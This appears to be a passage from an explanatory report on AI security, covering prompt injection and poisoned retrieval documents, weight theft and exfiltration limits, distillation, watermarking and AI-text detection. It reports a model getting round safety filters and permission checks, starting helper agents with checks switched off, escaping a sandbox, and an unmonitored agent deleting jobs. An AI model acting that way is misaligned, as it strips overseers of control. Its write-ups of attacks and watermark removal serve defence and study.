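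Like CaMeL, a permission limit rules out a class of action, but only if the agent has no other way to achieve the same result. An assistant with read-only email but an unrestricted web browser could still leak data through a website. The limit also has to be outside the model's control. During internal use, Anthropic found rare cases in which Fable 5.1 worked around safety filters or faulty permission checks, and very rare ones in which it started helper agents with the checks switched off. These cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored. The model was trying to finish its users' tasks, but an agent hijacked by an attacker could exploit the same gaps. An outside tester also saw the model use a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, to read files outside.

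The software can ask the user to approve actions that an agent sometimes needs to take. Before sending the file, it would show Maya the file's name and the recipient's address, and she would probably notice that something was wrong. The software should take these details directly from the command, because if the model wrote the description, a hijacked model could call the transfer a routine backup.

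Confirmation depends on Maya paying attention. If the assistant asks her 40 times a day and every request is harmless, she'll probably start approving them without reading. The assistant should therefore ask only before actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments, deletions and messages to new recipients. AgentDojo and similar benchmarks run without human users, so they do not measure how often users would approve a harmful action.

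Software can also make some of these decisions. Anthropic's "auto mode", now the default in its coding agent, combines the injection probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous commands. In a browser test with 110 scenarios and ten attempts at each, it reduced successful attacks on Fable 5.1 from 2.6% to zero, and on Fable 5 from 6.0% to 0.1%. The attacks were a fixed set that Anthropic had developed against an older model. Even with no failures in 110 scenarios, attacks of the same kind could still succeed in nearly 3% of scenarios. Unlike read-only access, the classifier only makes a successful attack less likely.

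### Planted documents in a search database

Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, which means they search a collection of documents for the passages that best match a question and add them to the model's prompt before answering. If someone asks about their company's refund rules, the assistant might read five passages out of a million. An attacker who can add a page to the collection only needs it to match the question well enough to be among those five, almost regardless of the collection's size.

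A planted page can contain hidden instructions, like the stranger's email, and the same defences apply. Chen and colleagues inserted 2 to 10 copies of the same request into each of about 11,000 news articles. The unprotected Llama model followed the request 52.9% of the time, and the Meta-SecAlign version never did. This was another fixed attack, so a determined attacker might do better. Reco, a security company, now tests poisoned knowledge bases as a separate route for attacking agents, alongside user messages and tool results.

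A planted page can also state something false, such as the wrong bank account for refunds. Such a page contains no instruction for a filter to detect, and a model that has learned to treat documents as information, not instructions, will still repeat the error. CaMeL's records of where values came from could help if a policy forbade payments to account numbers taken from pages outsiders can edit.

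The more basic protection is to control who can add or change documents, record each change, and show users the source of each answer. Maya's inbox is particularly exposed because anyone with her address can add to it. Unlike a document planted in training data, a planted page stops affecting new answers once someone deletes it, unless the assistant has saved its contents elsewhere.

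## Protecting model weights and the systems that hold them

A company's filters, account bans and power to withdraw a faulty model all depend on nobody else having the weights. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without these safeguards and use fine-tuning to remove its refusals. The company could not recall the copy, just as it could not recall weights it had published on purpose, and it might not know the copy existed.

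A thief might also get more than the public version of the model. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's own document, Mythos 5 is available by invitation only but has the same weights as the public Fable 5, so a thief who took one would have both.

Someone who steals a model still needs hardware to run it. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes up 2,000 gigabytes, which would fill the memory of at least 25 H100 chips. Renting those chips at $4 an hour each would cost about $100 an hour. That price would discourage a casual abuser but not a criminal group that expected to profit from the model.

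### Routes to the weights

Attackers can break in from outside, work with an insider, or go through a supplier. A 2024 report by RAND, a US research organisation, listed 38 distinct attack methods, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a page by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-authored the report. The table gives an example of each route.

| Route | Example | Main measures |
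|---|---|---|
| Outside intrusion | Attackers steal an engineer's password and move from machine to machine towards the weights | Physical security keys, separate networks, computers that run only approved programs |
| Insiders | An employee with legitimate access copies the weights | Few people with access, two-person approval, access logs |
| Suppliers | Attackers exploit a flaw in software that a vendor connects to the company's systems | Few connections, limited permissions, business software kept apart from the weights |

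Keeping few copies helps against all three, because each copy is another target. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops but were increasingly confining them to data centres. However, a company with millions of customers needs copies on many servers. Anthropic expects its weights to become harder to protect as it adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies.

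Two-person approval stops a single dishonest or deceived employee from copying the weights, but not two people working together or an administrator who can change the approval software. Secure hardware can reduce the number of people the company has to trust. Some chips keep a model encrypted in memory and release the key only to software that passes a check, so a data-centre worker cannot simply read the weights from the machine.

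Monitoring is meant to catch whatever gets past these barriers. It now has to cover AI agents as well as people, since developers give agents access to their internal systems. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes an employee who gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start helper agents with their permission checks switched off, and one helper deleted a large number of other computing jobs. Automated monitoring covered none of the agents, and Anthropic discovered the incident only because of the deletions. An agent that quietly copied files might have gone unnoticed. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the helpers, but its monitoring still does not cover all employees or all activity on sensitive machines.

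### Limiting outgoing data

The size of large models helps defenders because the weights take a long time to move through a low-bandwidth connection. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, from May 2025, describes "preliminary" limits on how fast data can leave the computing environments that hold its weights. If software detects an unusual flow, it can block the traffic. The limits are meant to be so low that even an attacker who controls much of the system would struggle to get the weights out before someone noticed.

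The time needed is the amount of data divided by the rate. If 2,000 gigabytes leave at no more than 1 gigabyte an hour, the theft takes

2,000 / 1 = 2,000 hours ≈ 83 days.

Copying the model's weights would take 27 minutes over an unrestricted connection of 10 gigabits a second. Restricting the connection so that the transfer takes 83 days makes the theft less valuable, because the best open-weight models may be as little as three months behind the leading closed ones, and the stolen model could lose much of its lead in that time.

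The calculation assumes that the thief needs the full-sized file and that all outgoing data counts towards a single limit. Both assumptions may be wrong. A thief could shrink the file by storing each weight in half a byte instead of two, which usually reduces a model's ability only slightly. If the company also set a separate limit for each of ten connections, the thief could use all ten at once.

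| Situation | Data to move | Total rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original sum | 2,000 GB | 1 GB an hour | 83 days |
| Weights compressed to a quarter | 500 GB | 1 GB an hour | 21 days |
| Compressed, with ten connections | 500 GB | 10 GB an hour | 2 days |
| Model with 7 billion parameters | 14 GB | 1 GB an hour | 14 hours |

The sum also depends on the thief being unable to raise the limit or carry the weights out on a drive. Most importantly, somebody has to notice the theft while it is happening. If a system normally sends out 50 gigabytes an hour, one extra gigabyte is a rise of 2%, which could easily look like ordinary fluctuation. A company therefore needs to know its normal traffic pattern, and Anthropic says that introducing the limits forced it to learn this.

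### RAND's five security levels

In their 2024 report for RAND, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues proposed five security levels, each defined by the strongest attackers a system could probably keep out. Customers and governments cannot tell from a list of controls which attackers a company can stop.

| Level | Attackers |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Organised cybercriminals and insiders |
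| 4 | Leading state-level hacking organisations in their standard operations |
| 5 | The most capable of these organisations, when the theft is a top priority |

Others have since adopted the scale. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* sets out requirements for the highest level, where attackers may have techniques years ahead of anything publicly known.

Anthropic calls its current protections AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), on its own scale. The shared number is a coincidence and does not mean that the company meets RAND's level 3. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic says that these protections are meant to stop cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that can combine several previously unknown software flaws. This is close to RAND's level 3 but leaves out the most dangerous insiders.

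Anthropic also says that no leading AI developer, itself included, can yet keep out the attackers it places out of scope. It cannot inspect its competitors' systems, so this is better evidence about Anthropic than about the others. The admission still matters because states have both strong reasons to steal a leading model and the computing power to run it.

The company lists ten of its controls, including two-person approval, physical security keys and a requirement that administrators of its cloud systems log in again every hour. In the public version, it blacked out its caveats to six of the ten and did not identify which six. The redactions may deny attackers useful information, but they also prevent outsiders from judging how complete the protection is.

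Anthropic expects theft of model weights to become more tempting as other safeguards improve. Stricter customer checks and better filters make the hosted model harder to misuse, so a copy without safeguards becomes more valuable.

### A recording device at OpenAI

In October 2026, FBI agents arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of planting a recording device in an executive conference room in San Francisco. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the company found the device on September 30, hidden in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Employee Charged Over Hidden Recording Device* (2026) adds that OpenAI dated the device's installation to about September 28 and found its contents encrypted.

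The company then put a camera in the room. Prosecutors allege that on October 5 the camera recorded the engineer checking behind the television, and that a bag he left elsewhere in the building contained his identification and a second device. Agents arrested him on October 9 on a charge of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. OpenAI fired him. His defence has asked the public to withhold judgment, and the complaint does not state what he might have wanted to do with any recordings.

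OpenAI said it had "no indications" that he had improperly accessed or taken weights, source code or customer data. This did not rule out the possibility that he had, and the investigation was still under way.

Controls on copying weights would not stop someone from recording a meeting about how to train the next model, and that information could be worth a lot to a competitor. RAND has published a separate set of five levels for protecting this kind of knowledge. It considers such knowledge much harder to contain than weights because it is spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories.

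### Cathedral's route into Anthropic

On October 26, 2026, the security startup Cathedral disclosed that its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. Cathedral did this under a programme that lets outsiders test Anthropic's security. Chowdhary (2026) reports in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that the agents exploited third-party software used for administration, sales, personnel and IT. They reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

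Anthropic confirmed that the startup Cathedral had accessed a limited set of systems but said it had not reached model weights, source code, customers' conversations or Claude's replies. According to the company, Cathedral had first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. A spokesperson quoted in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) said that monitoring had "flagged some of Cathedral's activity" before the startup reported it, and that Anthropic cut off access the same day.

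A response within a day would be fast enough to stop an 83-day theft of weights, but it was too slow to protect the much smaller business records. At 1 gigabyte an hour, an attacker could copy 12 gigabytes in 12 hours, which is only 0.6% of the example model but could hold millions of pages of text. Internal messages might also contain passwords or reveal who has access to the weights, which an attacker could use to plan a second intrusion.

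The two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the threat to national security, broke some of the programme's rules and did not disclose everything it had done. Cathedral says it accessed as little data as possible. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Washington Post's reporting, the newspaper asked Alex Stamos, a security chief at another AI company, to read Cathedral's report. He thought that the researchers had found a significant problem, that many companies have trouble securing outside software, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. Anthropic disabled the affected software until the vendors confirmed that they had fixed it.

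In April, contractors at companies that label Anthropic's data exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an access key. For about two weeks, the key gave them access to several models, including Mythos Preview, which was not on general release. Anthropic contained the breach within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors did not get any model weights, but they could still use a restricted model.

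### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another. Someone sends many prompts to the stronger model, saves the answers, and fine-tunes a weaker model to produce similar ones. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. It becomes a security problem when a competitor does it without permission.

Guarding the weights does not stop distillation, because someone copying a model needs only its answers, which the company sends to every customer. Limits on outgoing data do not help either, because the transcripts take up so little data. Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement in high-risk skills such as coding, cyberattacks or biology. If each transcript were 20,000 tokens long, at about four bytes per token,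 10,000 of them would take up 0.8 gigabytes and could be sent in under an hour even at the rate in the earlier example.

The resulting model only approximates the original. It is likely to be best at the tasks covered by the collected answers, and it cannot learn from answers that the original company's filters blocked. But it also lacks those filters, which run on that company's servers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* warns that a model built this way is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that the danger grows if its developer releases the weights.

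Developers can look for accounts that send huge numbers of similar prompts, especially prompts that seem designed to cover a skill systematically. Copiers can respond by dividing the prompts among many accounts, so that 10,000 prompts spread over 500 accounts come to only 20 each. The developer then has to connect the accounts through shared payment details, similar wording or coordinated timing. Honest customers can look much the same, for instance when a company tests its product on thousands of standard questions. Anthropic plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days to detect misuse visible only across many requests. These records could also help reveal distillation, but some customers chose the service on the condition that it would keep none of their data.

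A developer can also make its model's answers less useful for training other models. Anthropic shows customers a summary of the model's reasoning instead of the full text. With Fable 5, it began doing the same for the comments an agent writes between tool commands, using a smaller model to rewrite any comment of 50 to 500 tokens as a shorter paraphrase. Anthropic tested the defences by fine-tuning base models on transcripts from its service. The defences clearly reduced what the models gained in coding and cyberattack skills, but the results for biology were mixed. The company calls the defences "not yet highly robust" against deliberate attempts to get around them.

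### The accusations against Chinese companies

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is not itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use their models' answers to build competing models. Chinese officials had defended distillation in July talks as a standard technique, according to Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026).

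Sources also disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. Reuters quotes an unnamed US official as saying that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. American companies have a commercial interest in the question. Anthropic also supports restrictions on exports to China and argues that distillation undermines them.

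Account records could show how many answers a company collected, but not how much those answers improved its models. To measure that, someone would have to train the same model with and without the answers. Only the Chinese developers have the models and training data to do this properly.

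## Marking AI output with watermarks and provenance records

A company can't filter or take back text or media that has left its servers, but it can mark its output beforehand so that people can recognise it later. A watermark is a signal inside the content that software can find. A provenance record is signed data about a file's origin and later edits, attached to the file. Since August 2026 both the EU and California have required many AI companies to mark what their systems produce.

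### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token at a time. It scores every token in its vocabulary, and software converts the scores into probabilities and uses them to pick a token at random. A text watermark changes how the software picks. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". Either "overcast" or "grey" would fit, so the software can use a hidden rule to choose between them without making the sentence worse.

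Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, described a simple way to do this. For each new token, the software follows four steps:

1. It combines the preceding token with a secret key to get a number.
2. It uses that number to pick a favoured part of the vocabulary at random, say a quarter. The same key and preceding token always give the same quarter.
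3. It adds a fixed amount to the score of every favoured token.
4. It converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token as usual.

Adding 2 to a token's score multiplies its odds by about 7.4. If "overcast" and "grey" are equally likely and only "grey" is favoured, its probability rises from 50% to 88%. After a different word, "overcast" might be favoured instead, so readers notice no pattern.

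The detector needs the key but not the model. It works out the favoured tokens at each position and counts how often the text uses one. People who don't know the key will use favoured tokens about a quarter of the time by chance. The detector measures how far the count exceeds this with a z-score:

*z* = (*s* − *gT*) / √(*Tg*(1 − *g*)),

where *s* is the number of favoured tokens, *T* is the total number of tokens, and *g* is the share expected by chance. The bottom of the fraction is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation.

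Suppose a passage has 200 tokens, of which 80 are favoured, and *g* is 0.25. Unmarked text of this length would contain 50 favoured tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 6.1, so *z* is 30 / 6.1, or about 4.9. Using a bell-curve approximation, unmarked text would score this high less than once in a million passages. An exact calculation gives about once in 450,000.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest flagging text as watermarked when its z-score exceeds 4, which gives a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, a university that checked 10,000 human-written essays would expect 0.3 false flags, compared with 100 from a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human writing. A social network that checked a billion human-written posts would still expect about 30,000 false flags.

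This error rate is calculated mathematically rather than measured on a sample of human writing, so a writer's style should not affect it. Repetition is one exception. If "Obama" happens to be favoured after "Barack", an article that repeats the full name 30 times gets 30 favoured tokens from one coincidence. The detector can avoid this by counting each pair of tokens only once.

### Short and predictable text

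The watermark is much harder to detect in short passages. In the table, the share of favoured tokens stays at 40% and only the length changes.

| Tokens | Favoured tokens expected | Favoured tokens found | *z* | Approximate chance in unmarked text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6.25 | 10 | 1.7 | 1 in 24 |
| 50 | 12.5 | 20 | 2.4 | 1 in 140 |
| 100 | 25 | 40 | 3.5 | 1 in 3,800 |
| 200 | 50 | 80 | 4.9 | 1 in 2 million |

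Because *z* grows with the square root of the length, a passage needs four times as many tokens to double its score. At this strength, a passage needs about 134 tokens, or roughly 100 English words, to reach the threshold of 4.

Watermarks are weaker in predictable text because the software has little choice of words. After "Barack", a model might give "Obama" a probability of 99.9%. Even if the watermark favoured all the alternatives, their combined probability would rise only from 0.1% to 0.7%. If half of the 200 tokens were this predictable, about 25 of those 100 would be favoured by chance and 40 of the other 100, for a total of 65. The z-score would fall to 2.4, the same as for a passage of 50 tokens. Anthropic notes that its own watermark is sparse in factual passages and computer code for this reason.

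In tests by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, the detector found 98.4% of watermarks in 200-token passages. Most of the passages it missed were predictable text, such as near-copies of human writing that the model had memorised. OpenAI's results with its own method, textGrain, are weaker. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the detector found about 80% of marked 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones, at a target false positive rate of 1%. It did substantially worse on mathematics.

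A company could instead log everything its model writes and search the log for matches. The European Commission's *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026) examines logging as one of five methods. Logging does not require the model to have a free choice of words, but the company must keep every customer's conversations, and a short, common sentence could match by coincidence.

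### SynthID-Text's tournament

The favoured-list method slightly distorts a model's writing because it makes unlikely words more common on average. Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text avoids this by holding a tournament between candidate words. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, illustrate it with three rounds:

1. The software combines the key with the last four tokens to get a random number.
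2. It uses that number to give every token in the vocabulary three hidden scores of 0 or 1, one for each round.
3. It draws eight candidates according to the model's own probabilities, so a likely token may appear several times.
4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the token with the higher score for that round wins, and a coin toss settles ties. After three rounds, the last remaining candidate becomes the next token.

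The detector averages the hidden scores of all the tokens in a text. The average is about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text. If two words are equally likely to come next, the first round raises the expected score to 0.625, but if only one word is possible, it stays at 0.5. So this method also works less well on predictable text. Dathathri and colleagues add that more advanced models tend to be more certain of the next word, which suggests that text watermarks may weaken as models improve.

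The tournament does not distort the model's word choices on average, because the candidates come from the model's own probabilities and, averaged over many contexts, the hidden scores favour no word. But it makes the model's answers to the same question somewhat less varied.

The researchers mostly used 30 rounds. That would require about a billion candidates per token, but software can calculate an equivalent result without drawing them all. On one small model, this increased the time per token by only 0.57%.

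Google then tested the method on its Gemini chatbot by sending a random share of questions to a version with the watermark. Across about 20 million responses, the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings differed by 0.01% and 0.02%, small enough to be due to chance. People who compared answers to 3,000 questions side by side also saw no significant difference in quality. The live test is good evidence that users don't mind the watermark, but it did not measure how often the detector finds the watermark. Google now uses the method in Gemini, and Anthropic uses a version of it in Claude.

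### Watermarks in images, audio and video

Images and other media have much more room for a watermark than text does. A picture of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains three million colour values, and tiny changes to them are invisible. Developers usually train two neural networks together, an encoder that makes the changes and a decoder that detects them. During training, the developers crop, compress and otherwise damage the images before they reach the decoder, so the encoder learns to make changes that survive.

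Google's SynthID works on pixels in images and video and on the frequencies that make up a sound. According to Rijo (2026), in *Explaining SynthID*, the decoder is meant to find the mark even in files that people have cropped, compressed, filtered or captured in a screenshot. These changes affect a watermark in different ways:

- Cropping removes part of the signal. A mark spread over the whole image can survive this, but a very small crop may hold too little of it.
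- Compression throws away details that people are unlikely to notice, and an invisible watermark consists of such details. Strong compression can therefore erase it.
- Re-recording, such as filming a screen or playing a voice clip into a microphone, is usually harsher. It changes the resolution, colours and angle of a picture all at once, or adds echo and background noise to a sound.

In Google DeepMind's own October 2025 test, a version of SynthID for outside companies detected 99.72% of marked images after worst-case changes, with a false positive rate of 0.1%. The next best method detected 83.37%. These figures do not necessarily apply to SynthID's public detector, for which Google has given no error rates.

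Google opened its SynthID Detector to everyone in October 2026. It reports whether an image carries the watermark, and for audio and video it shows which segments carry it, so it can pick out a marked clip inside a genuine recording. It recognises output only from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the Korean company Kakao (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). Apple's models should follow "soon", according to Romero (2026, *Google's SynthID AI content detector expands globally*).

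Google says that more than 180 billion images and videos carry its watermark and that people run a million checks a day. If none of the files they checked were watermarked and the public detector had a false positive rate of 0.1%, it would raise a thousand false alarms a day.

### Provenance records

A provenance record can describe a file's history in detail, while a watermark can carry only a little information, often just the fact that it is there. Most large developers use a provenance standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), as do camera makers and photo-editing companies. C2PA records are also called Content Credentials.

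Suppose a news photographer takes a picture. The camera creates a record of the time and the device used, adds a cryptographic hash of the image, and signs the record and the hash with a secret key. A certificate links this key to the camera's maker. When an editor crops the picture, the editing program adds a second signed record that describes the crop and refers to the first record. An image generator can likewise sign a record stating that an AI model made an image it produces.

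Anyone can use the matching public key to check the signatures. Each record contains a hash of its file, which will not match if the file is altered or the record is moved to another picture.

A valid signature proves that someone with the key signed these statements and that neither the statements nor the file has changed since. It does not prove that the statements are true. If the photographer pointed her camera at a good screen showing an AI-generated flood, the camera would correctly sign a record that it had taken a photograph. Someone who stole the key could sign anything. Anyone can also create a key, so the checking software has to compare the certificate with a list of trusted signers.

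The record usually identifies a company's product, not a person. Anthropic's credentials, for example, show that Claude made or processed a file but contain nothing about the user. Claude may only have converted a file that somebody else made.

### How platforms lose the record

A provenance record is stored alongside the image data, so it is easy to lose. A screenshot creates a new file without it. Many social networks remove attached data from uploads to save space or protect users' privacy. A platform can also keep the record but never show it to users.

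Indicator, a publication about online deception, has audited several times whether platforms label AI-generated content. In October 2025 it published 516 posts with such content and found that five major platforms repeatedly failed to label them. *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes a smaller audit from March 2026, in which a reporter made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. All five platforms had promised to label AI-generated content, but they did so inconsistently. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best but still missed some.

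Some of these failures came from incompatible formats. *AI disclosure on social media*, by the news media standards body IPTC, explains that Meta's image generator uses an older kind of label than C2PA. Instagram, which Meta owns, recognised some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Ordinary handling causes other failures. In another test, Indicator found that saving an AI-generated video to a laptop before uploading it elsewhere stripped the record.

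A watermark can fill part of this gap because it stays in the image when the provenance record is lost. OpenAI has used both on its images since May 2026. But a platform still has to run the right detector and show users the result.

### The law and adoption in 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to mark AI-generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect, as far as this is technically feasible. Organisations that use these systems must disclose any deepfakes they publish. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility.

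| Date | What took effect |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | EU: marking duty for new systems; disclosure duties |
| 2 August 2026 | California: marks and free detectors for images, audio and video |
| 2 December 2026 | EU: marking duty for systems already on the market before August |
| 1 January 2027 | California: duties for large online platforms |

According to Ropes & Gray's *You talkin' to me?*, amendments that the Council of the EU adopted on 29 June gave older systems the extra four months. Companies do not have to mark content that was already in circulation. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update*.

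The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June, is a voluntary way to comply. Anthropic counts about 190 signatories. Information Age's *Anthropic's Claude to watermark AI-generated text* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft among the companies that have agreed to it, and notes that the rules exempt very short text.

California's AI Transparency Act applies to generative AI systems with more than one million monthly visitors or users. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that providers must add hidden marks and let users add a visible label. The law does not cover text. An amendment signed in October 2025 delayed the law's start from January to August 2026, as described in Orrick's *California delays its AI Transparency Act and passes new content laws* (2025).

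Providers must also offer a free tool for checking their own output. Soon after the law took effect, Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* reported that seven of 13 companies checked did not appear to have such a tool. Of the other six, only one had a detector that recognised all the test images from its own generator.

The table shows what three leading developers had introduced or announced by early October 2026 (Google and OpenAI) or early December (Anthropic).

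| Developer | Text | Images and other media | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | SynthID-Text in Gemini | SynthID and C2PA | Anyone, for media |
| OpenAI | textGrain announced for ChatGPT and Codex in the EU; optional for API customers worldwide | C2PA and invisible watermarks | Anyone, for images and audio; approved researchers and organisations, for text |
| Anthropic | A version of SynthID-Text, worldwide | C2PA on supported files | Anyone, for files; selected organisations, for text |

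A 2024 Wall Street Journal article, quoted in Language Log's *Watermarking AI output, again*, reported that OpenAI had had a text watermark ready for about a year while it debated whether to release it. In October 2026 OpenAI chose to make its new watermark a default only in the EU. Anthropic marks text everywhere because it has no durable way to limit the mark to one region. Anthropic's list of supported models includes many released before August. For some older models, the mark may be unreliable if a customer changes the settings that control randomness.

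### Removing and forging marks

Kirchenbauer and colleagues calculated that a watermark could still be detected, with a z-score of 6.3, after an attacker changed 200 of 1,000 tokens in the most damaging way possible. But they assumed a long text and a very strong watermark that bans half the vocabulary at each step. In OpenAI's test, the detector found only 17% of the watermarks after people changed 25% of the words.

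Editing does so much damage partly because each token's score depends on the tokens before it. In SynthID-Text, changing one token disturbs its own score and those of the next four. If someone changes a quarter of the tokens at random, about 24% of the scores (0.75⁵) stay intact. OpenAI's method may use a different number of preceding tokens, but any watermark that scores tokens this way has the same problem.

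It is even easier to have another model paraphrase or translate the text. To remove a watermark from an image, someone can have a second image generator redraw the image with small changes.

Users of open-weight models can leave out the watermark, because the software that picks each token normally adds it, not the weights. Christ, Gunn and colleagues have proposed altering the weights so that the text carries a mark whatever software runs the model. They prove that, under certain assumptions, nobody can remove the mark, but a user who retrains the model may be able to violate those assumptions.

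A forger tries instead to make genuine material look artificial. An attacker who studies enough marked text may learn which words the key makes more likely and imitate the pattern. Much more simply, a politician who wanted to discredit an authentic document could have Claude translate or rewrite it, then point to the watermark as proof that AI had invented it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers could accidentally make their own work look AI-generated if they use Claude to tidy up or translate a press release.

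Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. Light proofreading is less of a problem because it usually changes too few words for the detector to find the watermark.

### Secret and public detectors

A watermark is most useful if everyone can check for it, but attackers can use a public detector to test edits to a text or image until the mark disappears. If the company behind the watermark also publishes its key, attackers can calculate exactly which words to change, or forge a watermarked text that passes the detector on the first attempt.

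Companies can run a watermark detector on their own servers, which keeps the key secret and lets them limit use of the detector. Google's public detector has daily limits and bans automated bulk checks. These restrictions slow repeated testing, though an attacker could use several accounts.

OpenAI and Anthropic restrict access to their text detectors much more. OpenAI has cited the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. This concern is reasonable, since many teachers might otherwise use a weak result to accuse a student. However, the restrictions prevent the public from checking text for themselves or testing the companies' figures.

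Each company also has its own key, so a teacher with access to the detectors would have to check an essay with several of them. Each extra detector raises the risk of a false flag. If ten detectors each had a 1% false positive rate and their errors were independent, together they would flag nearly 10% of honest essays.

### Why a missing mark does not show human origin

A text or image with no detectable mark may have been made by a person, but it may also have come from an open-weight model, a company that adds no mark, or an older system. A mark may also be undetectable because the passage is too short or someone has edited it. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* gives several of these reasons and warns against treating unmarked material as human-made.

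Suppose 500 of 1,000 essays are AI-written, and 300 of those came from services that add watermarks. A set of detectors that finds 80% of the watermarks, with an overall false positive rate of 1%, correctly flags 240 essays and wrongly flags 5 human ones. Of the 755 unflagged essays, 260 (34%) are AI-written. If the students change a quarter of the words and detection falls to 17%, the AI-written share of unflagged essays rises to 48%, close to the 50% share among all 1,000.

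A flag is much more informative in this example. In the first case, 98% of the flagged essays came from AI. To assess the unflagged essays, a reader needs methods that look for signs of AI in the material itself.

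## Judging whether a text was written by AI

Text detectors look for signs of AI in the wording, so they can check text from any model, even if it has no watermark. Older detectors measure how predictable the words are, while newer ones are classifiers trained on large collections of human and AI writing. Both rely on differences of degree, because people and models use the same words and can write the same sentences.

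### Measuring how predictable the words are

A language model mostly picks words that it considers likely, so AI writing tends to be easier for another language model to predict than human writing is. The usual measure is perplexity, which the poisoning researchers also used to recognise gibberish. The detector runs a text through a language model and records the probability that the model gave each token before reading it. For *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

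perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*).

Suppose three tokens had probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, so the perplexity is 4, as if the model had been choosing between four equally likely tokens each time. If the last token had instead been an odd word with a probability of 1/1,000, the perplexity would be 20. Some detectors also measure how much perplexity varies through a text, which they call burstiness. People tend to mix plain sentences with surprising ones more than models do.

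People can write predictable text too, and detection methods based on perplexity can mistake it for AI writing. Emi and Spero (2024) point out in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* that these methods fail on the Declaration of Independence because language models have memorised it. Contracts, laboratory methods and essays in simple English are also predictable. The methods can also miss AI writing, since an unusual prompt can make a model produce unusual words.

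Later methods try to correct for this. DetectGPT changes some of the words and checks how far the text's probability falls, since the drop tends to be larger for a model's own output than for human writing. Binoculars uses two language models and compares how improbable the text is with how improbable one model's predictions are under the other. These methods need no training on labelled examples, but *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (Tufts, Zhao and Li) found that several freely available detectors, including Binoculars, caught little AI text when false positives were kept low.

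### Training a classifier on human and AI text

Pangram, a commercial detector, is a neural network trained on examples of both kinds of writing. Emi and Spero, who work for the company, started with about 28 million human documents from 2021 or earlier. They trained it as follows:

1. They took a sample of the human documents and had language models write a counterpart to each, on the same subject and of about the same length. Without this matching, the classifier could have learned to recognise topics or lengths instead of AI writing.
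2. They trained a first classifier on about 360,000 examples.
3. They ran it on the rest of the human documents and collected ones that it wrongly flagged.
4. They had language models write counterparts to these too, added both to the training set, and trained the classifier again.

They repeated the last two steps until the classifier stopped improving. Adding random examples had stopped helping early on because most were too easy for the classifier to learn from. Training the classifier on its own mistakes reduced its false positive rate on separate human-written documents from 2.29% to 0.02%.

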